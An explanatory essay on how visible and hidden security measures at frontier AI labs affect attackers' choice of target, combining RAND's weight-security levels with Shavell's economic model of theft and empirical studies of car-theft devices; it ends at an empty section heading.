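# Visible and hidden security at AI labs, and its effects on other labs

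## What is being protected, and what an attacker can see

Economists who study theft distinguish visible protection, such as bars across a window, which a thief knows about before he picks a target, from hidden protection, such as a safe inside the house, which he can discover only by breaking in. A burglar who sees bars may simply rob the house next door, but if he knows that many houses on the street have safes and cannot tell which, he has less reason to break into any of them. Shavell (1991), in *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*, built an economic model around this distinction, and later researchers tested parts of the idea, mostly with data on car theft.

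The same question now arises for frontier labs, the few companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each holds computer files that foreign governments would like to copy. A lab that strengthens its defences makes itself safer. Whether it also makes the other labs safer or diverts spies to them depends partly on what the spies can find out about its defences beforehand.

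### Model weights

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, describes the weights as billions of parameters that training adjusts and that represent what the model knows. Anyone who copies the file and has enough computing power can run the model without the company that made it.

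The weights are expensive to produce and cheap to use, which makes them attractive to steal. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the source of most of the vocabulary in later discussions of lab security, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It used an estimate that running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief who has the weights doesn't need the data, computing and research that went into training. They need only computers to run the model on and the model's architecture (how the weights are arranged), which RAND thought they might infer from the weights themselves.

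Someone who steals the weights also escapes supervision. A lab that sells access to its model over the internet can watch what customers do with it and close their accounts, as Anthropic did in 2026 with users whose requests could have supported biological weapons development. It can also train the model to refuse dangerous requests. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) pointed out that a thief can remove that safety training. This is much of the appeal for criminals. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), an essay on the labs' defences, argues that the hacking abilities of recent models such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 may rival those of some of the most sophisticated human attackers.

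Governments have a further motive. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) expect the economic value of frontier models to come increasingly from research the models do inside the labs, including AI research. A model that could do AI research might speed up the development of its successors, and the paper argues that states have strong incentives to acquire that ability or deny it to rivals.

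An attacker can get at a lab's work without copying its weights. The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, accused six Chinese firms of training their own models on answers extracted from American models over millions of requests, and said that this saved the firms time and money. A spy can also try to steal a lab's training methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that these methods are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that a short conversation can give some of them away. Weights are the closest thing a lab has to the valuables in a house, since they are one identifiable object that a thief either gets or does not get. The economics of burglary therefore fits them better than it fits a lab's other secrets.

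### A theft that leaves the file in place

Stealing a lab's weights differs from burglary because the lab still has them afterward, and its model works as before. The lab will learn of the theft only if it detects the copying or if the copy turns up somewhere.

It is possible to catch an attacker copying a frontier model, because the files take up terabytes and RAND noted that files of that size are easier to watch. But RAND also reported that most advanced, long-running intrusions of the kind state groups carry out last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed added that the great majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

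This affects how to read the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had already counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had leaked irreversibly, citing news reports about Meta and the French company Mistral. Those leaks are known because copies circulated publicly, but a government that stole a model for its own use would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

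At least one lab seems to have missed this. The Washington Times (2024) reported an account from Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, of a lab security official who was unconcerned about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembling the lab's work had appeared. The story is third-hand and names nobody, but the reasoning is bad either way because it assumes that a thief will reveal what he stole. Gladstone's founders, by contrast, told the newspaper that American AI work was "being stolen on a routine basis", but offered no public evidence. The number of successful state thefts of frontier weights is unknown and could be zero.

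So nobody can count thefts from AI labs before and after a security measure spreads, as criminologists do with car thefts. Any conclusion about labs has to come from other kinds of theft, from models, or from argument.

### Security levels and where the labs stand

Most people in the field describe how well a lab defends its weights using RAND's scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5. RAND interviewed about thirty experts from government, the security industry and the labs, and listed 38 ways to gain access to weights, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. It sorted attackers into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defined each security level by the category it should stop.

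| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what RAND lists for it |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs: hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks (OC1) | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists making a moderate effort (OC2) | Weights only on servers, mandatory outside reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees (OC3) | Tight limits on who can reach the weights, two independent layers of security |
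| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies (OC4) | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5) | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The definition of SL5 is worded more weakly than those of the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system is one that could plausibly be claimed to do so. The attackers also differ in scale. RAND's OC4 covers institutions that can run more than 100 such operations a year. For SL5, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, who are drafting a standard for that level, describe an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and access that a state has built up over decades. RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching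 SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community.

The scale is rough, because RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed more about each higher level. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A lab at "SL4" has therefore met a list of measures that some specialists consider sufficient for that level's purpose, but it has not necessarily shown that it can keep a state out.

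Published estimates put most frontier labs at or near SL3. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4 measures and some much further behind. She stressed that this was her own estimate and that no lab had stated it. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written in 2026 after the release of GPT-5.5, rates the leading companies as broadly equivalent to SL3, but also lists a series of lapses at Anthropic that spring, including unauthorized users reaching Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, criticises AI organisations worldwide, including the private labs, for not yet adopting systematic and sustainable security practices.

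None of these is an audit. Three of the contributors to *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker among them, work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments to labs and governments and could gain if labs believed their security had far to go. They disclosed the conflict, and RAND had independent reviewers look for its influence. The two estimates on RAND's scale leave some doubt about whether every leading lab can defend against criminal gangs and its own staff. Neither places a leading lab as a whole at SL4, the level meant to withstand ordinary state operations. The task force behind the SL5 standard wants labs to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but RAND warned that some of the required work may take years.

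### What the attacker knows

A security level describes how hard it is to steal from a lab, but not whether a thief can tell how hard it is. Shavell calls a precaution observable if a thief can ascertain it before attempting the theft, and unobservable otherwise. Iron bars on a house are observable because anyone can see them from the street. A safe is unobservable because a thief may not be able to tell that the house has one until he is inside.

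The definition concerns what the thief knows, which can be quite different from what the public knows. Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that staff had complained to the company's leaders about weak controls since before ChatGPT launched in 2022 (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, The Indian Express, 2026). They said anyone who could open the company's code could read technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI answered that it keeps its most sensitive work in separate, restricted repositories, and that the main repository does not hold the weights. The public learned of the weak controls years after employees did. An employee who had decided to work for a foreign government would have known about them all along, and an outsider with access to OpenAI's systems might have too. A hacker broke into the company's systems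 in 2023, and in July 2026 researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI broke into employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached some internal systems, including the main code repository.

A lab's protection can therefore be visible even if the lab has never mentioned it in public, provided attackers have already mapped it. A lab can also announce that its security is excellent without changing what a foreign intelligence service knows, either because the service had already found out or because it does not believe the announcement. Publishing changes what attackers can see only to the extent that it tells them something they did not know and gives them reason to believe it.

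An attacker can also know that a measure is common without knowing where it is. Shavell's thieves know from long experience that houses have safes, but they cannot observe whether a particular house has one. Suppose a thief would get $1,000 from a house without a safe and $200 from a house with one, and that half the houses on a street have safes. If he cannot tell them apart, he expects $600 from every house, so the owners without safes share in the protection. If every house with a safe has a sign on its door, he expects $1,000 at each house without a sign, and he goes there. The safes are the same in both cases, and in both the thief knows that half the houses have one.

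In practice, visibility comes in degrees. Even in his discussion of observable precautions, Shavell suggests thinking of a thief who perceives each house's defences with some error and enters the one that looks weakest. Similarly, a spy who has studied a lab for months probably has a good idea of some defences and a poor idea of others.

### Effects on the other labs

An externality is a cost or benefit that one party's choice imposes on others who had no part in it. Security produces both kinds. Ayres and Levitt studied LoJack, a car tracking device that thieves cannot spot. In the abstract of *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, they observe that visible measures such as deadbolts may shift crime to people without them, while hidden measures may protect people who never paid for them.

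Diversion, which criminologists usually call displacement, is the harmful effect in which one target's protection sends the attacker to another target. For example, a spy agency might find OpenAI too hard to break into and turn to a weaker company with a similar model. Deterrence is the helpful effect in which protection across the whole set of targets makes attacking less worthwhile and so reduces the total number of attacks. Loss reduction is different from both because it is the owner's own benefit when a thief gets in but takes less.

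Deterrence depends partly on the penalty, which is what an attacker loses by running into protection, beyond the failed attempt itself. A car thief may go to prison. A spy agency working from abroad has less to fear from the police, but it can lose its tools. RAND noted that an attacker who uses a secret flaw in widely used software risks exposing the flaw and losing the chance to use it in other operations.

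One lab's protection may help or harm other labs, and the effect may depend on whether the lab publishes how strong its protection is. The burglary examples suggest that visible protection harms the neighbours and hidden protection helps them. If the same holds for labs, a lab that published its security level would harm the others by diverting attackers to them. That inference assumes that the attacker would not otherwise have known the security level and would settle for a different lab's model.

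## A model of theft when protection is visible and when it is hidden

Shavell compared the protection that households buy when each thinks only of itself with the joint optimum, the level they would choose if they decided together. He showed that, relative to this optimum, they buy too little hidden protection, such as concealed safes. They may buy too much visible protection, such as window bars, but under some conditions they buy too little of that as well.

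### One device on one street

Suppose every house on a street has a 10% chance of a burglary each year, and a burglar who gets in takes $1,000. Each household loses an average of $100 a year. A shop sells a device that makes valuables slower to reach, so a burglar leaves with only $950. The numbers are illustrative, but the reasoning follows Shavell's.

| Who has the device | Chance of entry | Burglar takes | Expected loss | Owner's gain, before the price |
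|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10% | $1,000 | $100 | – |
| One household, hidden | 10% | $950 | $95 | $5 |
| One household, visible | 8% | $950 | $76 | $24 |
| Every household | 9.5% | $950 | $90.25 | $9.75 |

If burglars cannot see the device, they target a lone buyer as often as before but take $50 less each time. At a 10% annual risk of burglary, this is worth $5 a year to the buyer. If burglars can see the device, some of them choose a neighbour's house instead. The buyer's risk falls to 8% and the gain rises to $24 a year, of which about $20 comes from this diversion.

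When every household has the device, none can divert burglars to a neighbor. But burglary pays slightly less everywhere, so burglars do slightly less of it, and the risk falls to 9.5%. Each household gains $9.75, whether or not burglars can see the devices.

If the device is hidden and costs $8, nobody buys it, because a buyer would gain only $5. Yet if everybody bought it, each household would come out $1.75 ahead. If the device is visible and costs $15, everybody buys it, because each household expects to gain $24. But once they all have it, each has paid $15 for a benefit of $9.75. No household can escape this by getting rid of its device alone. If a lone unprotected house faced a risk of, say, 11.5%, its expected loss would rise to $115, and its owner would do better to keep paying.

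Visibility can also help. Every household buys a visible device that costs $8 because each hopes to divert burglars to other houses. None succeeds, since every house has the device, but all are better off for having it.

### What one household buys

Shavell's full model allows any amount of protection, while the example allowed only one device. It has many identical households, many identical thieves and no police. A household spends x on precautions. A thief who enters takes s(x), which falls as x rises, but each added dollar reduces it by less than the one before. The chance of entry is p. The household chooses x to minimize its expected loss plus its spending, p·s(x) + x.

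Thieves decide how much effort to put into stealing. Each unit of effort gets a thief into one house, and each further unit is more burdensome than the last, so he continues until the burden of entering the next house would equal what he would take from it. If all households protect themselves better, s(x) falls and he stops sooner. The chance of entry, p, is the total number of houses that thieves enter divided by the number of households.

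When thieves cannot see precautions, a household has no influence over p. A thief chooses houses without knowing what they contain, and one safe among thousands of houses makes no noticeable difference to how much stealing goes on. The household keeps spending until

−p·s′(x) = 1

Here s′(x) is the change in the thief's takings when the household spends one more dollar. It is negative, so the minus sign turns it into a saving. The left side is the expected saving from the last dollar, and the household stops spending when that saving equals one dollar. At an entry risk of 10%, the household stops when the last dollar of protection would reduce a thief's takings by $10.

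When thieves can see precautions, a household's risk depends on how its protection compares with everyone else's. Shavell writes this risk as p(x|x′), the chance of entry for a household that spends x while all the others spend x′. The condition becomes

−p₁(x|x′)·s(x) − p(x|x′)·s′(x) = 1

The added term measures diversion. Here p₁ is the change in the household's risk when it spends one more dollar and its neighbours' spending stays the same. Multiplying p₁ by s(x) gives the value of the burglaries that this dollar shifts to other households.

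It follows that households spend more on visible protection than on hidden protection, which is Shavell's first proposition. At the level where a household would stop spending on hidden protection, the last dollar already pays for itself by reducing losses. If the protection is visible, that dollar also diverts thieves to other households, so it is worth spending more. But the households are identical and all end up spending the same amount, so the extra spending makes none of them a less attractive target than its neighbours.

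### What the households would buy together

A condominium association can do what its members cannot do separately, which is to change everyone's protection at once. Shavell mentions such an association deciding that every home should have window bars or a safe. It would take into account that thieves steal less when all the homes are harder to rob, and it would raise spending until

−p′(x)·s(x) − p(x)·s′(x) = 1

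The first term is deterrence, where p′(x) is the change in everyone's risk when every household spends one more dollar. The second is loss reduction, as before. Diversion no longer appears, because households that act together cannot send thieves to one another.

Households deciding alone therefore always buy less hidden protection than the joint optimum. Each counts the reduction in its own losses but ignores deterrence, because nearly all the benefit of deterring thieves goes to other people. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* estimates that LoJack buyers receive less than ten percent of the device's total benefit to society.

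Visible protection may be above, below or at the joint optimum, because the household considers diversion while the association considers deterrence, and either effect can be larger. Shavell describes a homeowner who believes that window bars will almost certainly send a thief elsewhere, while bars on every house would only halve burglaries. That homeowner has a stronger reason to buy bars than the association does.

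Deterrence depends on how strongly thieves respond when their takings shrink. Shavell's equations imply that the deterrence term equals the loss reduction term multiplied by the percentage fall in burglaries caused by a 1% fall in takings. In the example, takings and risk both fell by 5%, so the two effects were almost equal, at about $5 each. If thieves did not respond at all, a device in every house would be worth only $5 to each household. Households would then buy the right amount of hidden protection without any help, and every dollar they spent on diversion would be wasted for the group as a whole.

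### How accurately thieves can see

The size of the diversion effect depends on how well thieves can compare houses. Even in Shavell's visible case, thieves judge protection with some error. As the error shrinks, diversion grows without limit, and households spend too much. As the error grows, diversion shrinks towards zero, and visible protection has nearly the same effect as hidden protection, which households buy too little of.

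Shavell avoided assuming perfect visibility because the model might then have no equilibrium. If thieves could judge protection without error, a household could escape burglary entirely by protecting itself slightly better than its neighbours. The neighbours would do the same, and spending would rise until stealing no longer paid. At that level, though, a household might prefer to spend nothing and risk burglary, so spending may never settle.

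Owners also have a reason to advertise hidden protection, as Shavell notes of car owners who put an alarm sticker on the window. In the example, if burglars believed the sticker, the owner's gain would rise from $5 to $24, mostly at the neighbours' expense. The sticker works only if burglars know that nobody can get one without the alarm. Otherwise people without alarms will use stickers too, and burglars will learn to ignore them.

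### Counting the thief's gain

The joint optimum is the level of protection that is best for the victims as a group. Shavell also worked out the level that is best for society as a whole, including thieves, which is lower.

This is because he treats theft as a transfer. When a burglar takes $1,000 in cash, the household is $1,000 poorer and the burglar is $1,000 richer, so the total is unchanged. Society loses only the money people spend on protection and the effort thieves put into stealing. Loss reduction therefore doesn't benefit society. If a safe keeps $50 from a burglar who comes anyway, the household has $50 more and the burglar has $50 less.

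Deterrence still counts, and at its full value. A thief keeps stealing until the last house is barely worth the trouble, so a burglary that brings him $1,000 at that point costs him about $1,000 in effort. Preventing it saves society that effort. The condition for the social optimum is therefore the condition for the joint optimum with loss reduction removed:

−p′(x)·s(x) = 1

Because society has one benefit fewer to count than the victims do, it should stop spending on protection sooner than they would like. In the example, a device in every house saves between $4.75 and $5 of burglars' effort per household. The hidden device costs $8, so by this standard it is not worth buying, even though the households would gladly have bought it together.

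Households acting separately may spend more or less on protection than is best for society, whether or not thieves can see their precautions. Under Shavell's equations, households spend too little on hidden protection only if a 1% fall in takings cuts burglary by more than 1%. He suggests that the state could subsidise protection where people buy too little and tax it where they buy too much, provided that it could work out the right level, though a government cannot easily tax or subsidise a habit such as locking the door.

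Shavell acknowledges two objections to treating theft as a transfer. Stolen goods often end up with people who value them less than the owners did, and fear of theft may discourage people from working. He adds that anyone who wants to count stolen property as a loss and ignore the thief's costs should use the victims' joint optimum instead. That is the more natural standard for AI labs, since few people worried about a foreign government copying a model would count the government's gain as a benefit.

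### Clotfelter's earlier version

Shavell credits the basic idea to Clotfelter (1978), whose *Private security and the public safety* discusses how one victim's reasons for preventing crime differ from those of victims as a group. By Shavell's account, Clotfelter's precautions change the chance of a theft but not the amount the thief takes. Clotfelter also does not explicitly model how thieves behave, so he cannot distinguish visible precautions from hidden ones. He judges the outcome by the victims' welfare, counting the theft itself as a cost and leaving out the thief's effort.

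Loss reduction matters a good deal in the hidden case. If the device in the example did not limit what a burglar took, a lone buyer would have no reason to buy a hidden one at any price.

Clotfelter reached a more definite conclusion about visible protection than Shavell did. According to Collett-Schmitt's *Alarming Behavior*, a 2008 dissertation on burglar alarms, he argued that diversion leads too many households to protect themselves, because criminals' gains probably do not make up for victims' losses. She also describes a result by De Meza and Gould (1992), who assumed that the expected loss from burglary rises with the number of alarms and concluded that either every household should have an alarm or none should.

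### When visible protection always harms the neighbours

Shavell left open whether people buy too much or too little visible protection. Hotte and van Ypersele (2008), in *Individual protection against property crime*, conclude that visible protection always has a negative externality. In their analysis, thieves put less effort into robbing a visibly protected house, but they earn as much as before from each unit of effort they still spend on it. When the protection is hidden, thieves spend as much effort on the house as before and earn less from it.

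*Property Crime with Private Protection* (Hotte, Valognes and van Ypersele, 2009) models thieves who can see both the wealth and the protection of every potential victim and divide their time among them. The more time thieves spend on one victim, the less each further hour brings in, so they move around until an hour earns the same everywhere.

Suppose an hour of stealing earns $50 at every house. One household improves its visible protection, and an hour there now earns $40. Thieves leave for other houses until the return for those who stay has climbed back almost to $50. The extra thieves lower the return at the other houses slightly, perhaps to $49.90. Some thieves may then give up stealing, which is a form of deterrence. But protection at a neighbour's house has not changed, so an hour there can earn less only if thieves are spending more hours there, which leaves the neighbour worse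 off even though some thieves have quit.

This is why, in Hotte and van Ypersele's analysis, a fall in the general return to crime hurts a victim when protection is visible but helps him when it is hidden. When protection is hidden, thieves cannot pick out the easier houses, so a lower average return means less stealing. Hotte and van Ypersele add that hidden protection has the opposite of a diversion effect, presumably because a thief who wastes time on a concealed safe has less time to rob the neighbours.

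Shavell's result is probably more cautious because his thieves sometimes enter a well-protected house by mistake and come away with less, which makes stealing less attractive in general. The thieves in the companion model make no such mistakes, so visible protection in that model lacks this general deterrent effect.

Baumann and Friehe (2012), in *Private Protection against Crime when Property Value is Private Information*, also find that people buy too much visible protection when the number of thieves is fixed and thieves can see what each property is worth. Their main argument concerns thieves who cannot see this and may take protection as a sign of valuables. They measure the outcome by the value of the stolen goods plus the cost of protection, and report that Hotte and van Ypersele do the same. This measure corresponds to Shavell's joint optimum, so the disagreement with Shavell about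 visible protection is not about whether to count the thief's gain.

All of these results treat a diverted theft as a pure loss to somebody else, which can be wrong when victims differ. *"Eggshell" Victims, Private Precautions, and the Societal Benefits of Shifting Crime* argues that the people whom a crime would hurt most tend to take the most precautions. If so, diversion moves crime towards people who suffer less from it. For example, if a burglary would do $3,000 of harm to one household, in damage and distress, but $1,000 to its neighbour, diverting it to the neighbour leaves society $2,000 better off. This benefit cannot arise in Shavell's model, because its households are identical.

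### Thieves who choose how hard to look

The models so far treat how much a thief can see as fixed. In *Crime, wealth, and protection*, by Decreuse, Mongrain and van Ypersele, the thief chooses how hard to search. He enters a neighbourhood and comes across one house at random. Searching harder raises his chance of finding a second house, and if he finds one, he robs whichever of the two pays better.

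When thieves compare more houses, a household gains more by being better protected than the one it is compared with, so households invest more, and some invest much more than others. These differences make comparing houses more worthwhile, so thieves search even harder. Two similar neighbourhoods can therefore end up with very different levels of crime prevention and searching, one with a lot of both and the other with little of either.

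Thieves have more reason to compare houses in rich neighbourhoods, so households there can keep adding protection until thieves prefer poorer areas. The published version of the paper, *Property crime and private protection* (Decreuse, Mongrain and Ypersele, 2022), reports that a calibrated model reproduces the Canadian pattern of burglary and protection across incomes. In the earlier draft, the number of thieves is fixed, so competition over protection in rich areas moves crime to people with less to spend on locks without reducing the total.

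## Evidence on whether visible protection sends thieves to other targets

Shavell's model leaves open whether visible protection does more to divert thieves or to deter them. Car theft is a good test because owners report almost every stolen car, as insurers require, and manufacturers have often put a new security device in some cars years before others. Researchers have studied three of these devices closely: the steering lock, the LoJack tracker as Ford sold it in Mexico, and the electronic immobiliser. Thieves could not always see the device, but they could tell roughly which cars had it because each device came with particular models or model years.

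### Steering locks in Britain and West Germany

A steering column lock stops the wheel from turning once the driver has taken out the key. British manufacturers agreed with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to put one in every new car by January 1971, at a cost of about £10 a car. The agreement did not cover cars already on the road. A letter on the number plate showed a car's age, so a thief could guess whether it had a lock.

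Mayhew, Clarke and colleagues, in *Crime As Opportunity*, compared car thefts in London in 1969 and 1973. They took up to 40 thefts from late in each year in each of the 23 main police divisions, and counted how many involved cars no more than three years old. Very few cars that new had a lock in 1969, but all of them did by 1973.

Newer cars' share of thefts fell from 20.9% in 1969 to 5.1% in 1973, although their share of the cars on the road rose slightly, from 34% to 37%. A newer car was therefore about half as likely to be stolen as an older one in 1969, and about a tenth as likely in 1973. Thieves do not seem to have lost interest in new vehicles generally. New vans, lorries and motorcycles, which the agreement did not cover in the same way, accounted for 22.5% of thefts of those types of vehicle in 1973, up from 19% in 1969.

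The locks did not reduce the total number of car thefts. Mayhew and colleagues estimated that the risk to a newer car fell to about a third of its earlier level, while the risk to an older car nearly doubled. They attributed only part of that increase to diversion, which seems right because car theft was growing anyway. Webb (1994) reports in *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft* that thefts nationally were 42% higher in 1973 than in 1969. If that growth had been spread evenly over cars of all ages, it would explain perhaps half of the extra risk to older cars, and most of the rest is probably diversion.

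West Germany, by contrast, required a lock or similar device on every new car and motorcycle from July 1961, except the slowest. Other vehicles already in use had to have one by the end of June 1962. In 1963, the first full year in which the rule covered both new and existing vehicles, motor vehicle thefts were 20% lower than in 1960. Thefts per registered vehicle kept falling for several years.

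Criminologists used to cite a much larger fall. Mayhew and colleagues reported that German car thefts dropped by 62% between 1960 and 1963, a figure that Webb gives as 63%. Webb explains that the figure was wrong because the 1960 count included motorcycles, which the German federal police began counting separately in 1963.

The two figures are consistent once motorcycles are counted. Suppose thieves took 100 vehicles of all kinds in 1960. A 20% fall leaves 80 in 1963, and the "62% fall" comes from comparing the 38 cars among those 80 with all 100 vehicles taken in 1960. The other 42, just over half, would be motorcycles and mopeds, in line with the 40% to 70% share that Webb found from 1963 on. How far thefts of cars alone fell is unknown, because separate figures for the earlier years don't exist. The error probably also inflated the estimate by Mayhew and colleagues that the German locks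 had prevented 2.6 million car thefts by 1973, at about £70 each, since they started from the 1960 theft rate.

Even the corrected German result is better than the British one, where total thefts rose. The natural explanation is that German thieves had no large stock of cars without locks to turn to, but differences between the locks may also have mattered. Germany tested its locks centrally, whereas London police officers who had to move illegally parked cars in 1971 found that they could overcome many of the British ones.

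German thieves could steal mopeds and motorcycles instead of cars, and by 1980 these made up 70% of all motor vehicle thefts. The law did not cover the slowest mopeds, and on the others a thief could force the lock with the handlebars or lift the front wheel and push the machine away. Some of these thieves probably would have stolen cars otherwise, though Webb's figures cannot show how many.

### A hidden tracker that Ford advertised

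LoJack is a small radio transmitter hidden in a car. When the owner reports a theft, the company switches it on and police can follow the signal. The car carries no sticker, so in the United States, where any owner could buy the device, thieves could not tell which cars had it.

In Mexico, thieves could tell which new Fords had the tracker, although the transmitter itself was still hidden. Ford was the tracker's only customer there. It installed the device free in certain new models in certain states and had its dealers advertise which models had it. Ford began with the Windstar minivan in Jalisco in 2001, added three states around Mexico City in 2002, and from 2003 sold nine models with the device.

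Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, measured how thefts changed after LoJack was introduced in some Mexican states, using every theft that insurers recorded from 1999 to 2004. The usual method compares the change in states with LoJack to the change in states without it, which gives the wrong answer if thieves move from one to the other. Suppose thefts fall from 100 to 50 in Jalisco, which has LoJack, and rise from 100 to 110 in the state next door because thieves move there. LoJack would appear to have prevented 60 thefts, when it had prevented 40.

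He therefore used an interrupted time series, which compares each group of cars with its own past. He divided the cars into four groups: the Fords with LoJack, the same Ford models in states without coverage, other models in the covered states, and other models elsewhere. For each he estimated how thefts departed from their earlier level and trend once LoJack arrived in the state, or in the nearest covered state. In simplified form,

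expected thefts = cars at risk × exp(usual level for that model and state + state trend + age of car + β)

where β is the change that came with LoJack. For the Fords with the device β was −0.66, and since exp(−0.66) is about 0.52, their risk of theft fell by 48%.

| Group of cars | Thefts a year before LoJack | Change in risk | Change in thefts a year (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoJack models, covered states | 247 | −48% | −119 (2) |
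| Same models, other states | 42 | +52% | +22 (5) |
| Other models, covered states | 3,873 | −8% | −298 (236) |
| Other models, other states | 824 | +5% | +42 (49) |

Insurers record a theft even if the police recover the car, so the 48% fall means thieves tried less often. About 18% of the prevented thefts (22 out of 119) were replaced by thefts of the same models in states without LoJack. In the closest third of those states, within about 320 kilometres, the theft risk for these models rose by 156%. Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear change further away.

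He found no clear shift to other models, and no extra thefts of other makes in the same categories, such as minivans and family saloons. He suggests that the market for stolen parts is the reason. A workshop that needs a Windstar door can't use one from a Volkswagen, so when Windstars became risky to steal in one state, workshops got them from another.

The estimates for other models, however, are too imprecise to show whether thieves switched to them. In the covered states, the 95% range for other models runs from about 760 fewer thefts a year to about 165 more. An increase of 165 would be larger than the whole reduction among protected Fords. The estimate for other models in other states is also uncertain, but if its central figure of 42 additional thefts is right, the share of prevented thefts that reappeared outside the covered states rises from 18% to over half.

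That would be closer to the result in an earlier version of the research, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008), which put the fall in risk at 55% and concluded that thefts in neighbouring states replaced most of the thefts LoJack had prevented. As in the published version, the largest increase there was in the same Ford models, but the earlier version also counted other cars. The published figure of 18% is the better one to use, though the change between versions is a reason not to rely on it heavily.

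An interrupted time series also counts the effects of anything else that changed at the same moment as effects of LoJack. Gonzalez-Navarro checked that theft risk for the chosen models had been flat beforehand and that Ford had not picked models whose thefts were already rising. He also used the most distant states as an unaffected comparison group, and found that theft risk fell by about 43% for the protected cars and showed the same increase for those models in the nearer states without coverage.

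After a free first year, owners had to pay about $100 a year to keep the tracking service, and only 60% did. Thieves could see that a car was a Windstar but not whether its owner had paid. The device cut the risk of theft by 51% in a car's first year on the road and by 44% in its second, so owners who did not pay seem to have kept much of the protection. Either thieves did not know that the service could lapse, or a 60% chance of a working tracker deterred them almost as much as a certain one.

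### Immobilisers and the half-protected fleet

An electronic immobiliser prevents the engine from starting without the right key, so a thief cannot hot-wire the car. A thief can't see one from the pavement, and most owners don't know they have one, but newer cars were much more likely to have one. Carmakers began installing immobilisers around 1990, and they spread at different speeds in different countries, partly because only some governments made them compulsory in new cars.

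Morgan, Shaw and colleagues (2016) used those differences as a natural experiment in the Home Office study *Reducing criminal opportunity*. They estimated the year in which half of all vehicles had an immobiliser in each of seven countries, counting England and Wales as one country and Scotland as another, and compared police figures for the five years before and after that year.

| Country | Compulsory in new cars | Half of vehicles protected (estimate) | Vehicle thefts, 5 years before | Vehicle thefts, 5 years after | Burglary, 5 years after |
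|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 1998 | 2000 | −33% | −41% | −29% |
| Scotland | 1998 | 2000 | −31% | −35% | −33% |
| Netherlands | 1998 | 2000 | −5% | −44% | +5% |
| Sweden | 1998 | 2000 | +9% | −39% | −16% |
| Australia | 2001 | 2000 | +9% | −46% | −40% |
| United States | never | 2006 | −2% | −34% | −4% |
| Canada | 2007 | 2006 | −6% | −46% | −24% |

Before the halfway point, vehicle thefts were falling in some countries and rising in others. Afterwards they fell by 34% to 46% in all seven. The steep fall came about six years later in the United States and Canada than elsewhere, as expected from the device's slower spread there.

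Burglary rates offer a rough check on whether immobilisers reduced vehicle theft, since immobilisers don't protect houses. The evidence is most convincing in the Netherlands, where burglary rose slightly while vehicle thefts fell by 44%, and in the United States, where burglary barely changed while vehicle thefts fell by a third. In Scotland the two crimes fell at nearly the same rate, and vehicle thefts had been dropping almost as fast before 2000, so immobilisers may have added little there. In Australia burglary fell nearly as much as vehicle theft, and a sudden drop in heroin use is one proposed cause of the general decline.

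Vehicle thefts in England and Wales began to fall in 1993, when fewer than 5% of vehicles had immobilisers. From two exploratory estimates, Morgan and colleagues attribute between a quarter and a half of the total fall to immobilisers. They stress that they had no control group and that their account is only a plausible reading of past data.

The halfway mark is also inexact, because it depends on estimates of how many vehicles had the device. Other researchers calculated that only about 30% of American cars had one as late as 2010. Morgan and colleagues think that figure is somewhat low, but if it is right, American thefts fell steeply well before half the fleet had the device. A safer conclusion than a 50% tipping point is that a device reduces total thefts only a little while it is rare and a lot once it is common.

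Australia's best-selling cars had immobilisers by about 1992, but total thefts kept rising until 2001 as thieves turned to older vehicles. In 2000 they clearly preferred cars 10 to 20 years old.

Western Australia tried to reduce the number of older cars without immobilisers. From 1997 it subsidised owners who added the device to their existing cars. Few did, so in 1999 the state made immobilisers compulsory in new cars and in any car under 25 years old that changed hands. By 2008 thieves in Western Australia most often took cars less than five years old, whereas nationally they most often took cars 15 to 19 years old. Thefts in the state had fallen 64% from their peak by 2009, while Australia as a whole took until 2013 to reach a 62% fall. The law probably sped up the decline, although thefts in the state had arguably begun to fall before the scheme started.

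### What decides how many thefts move

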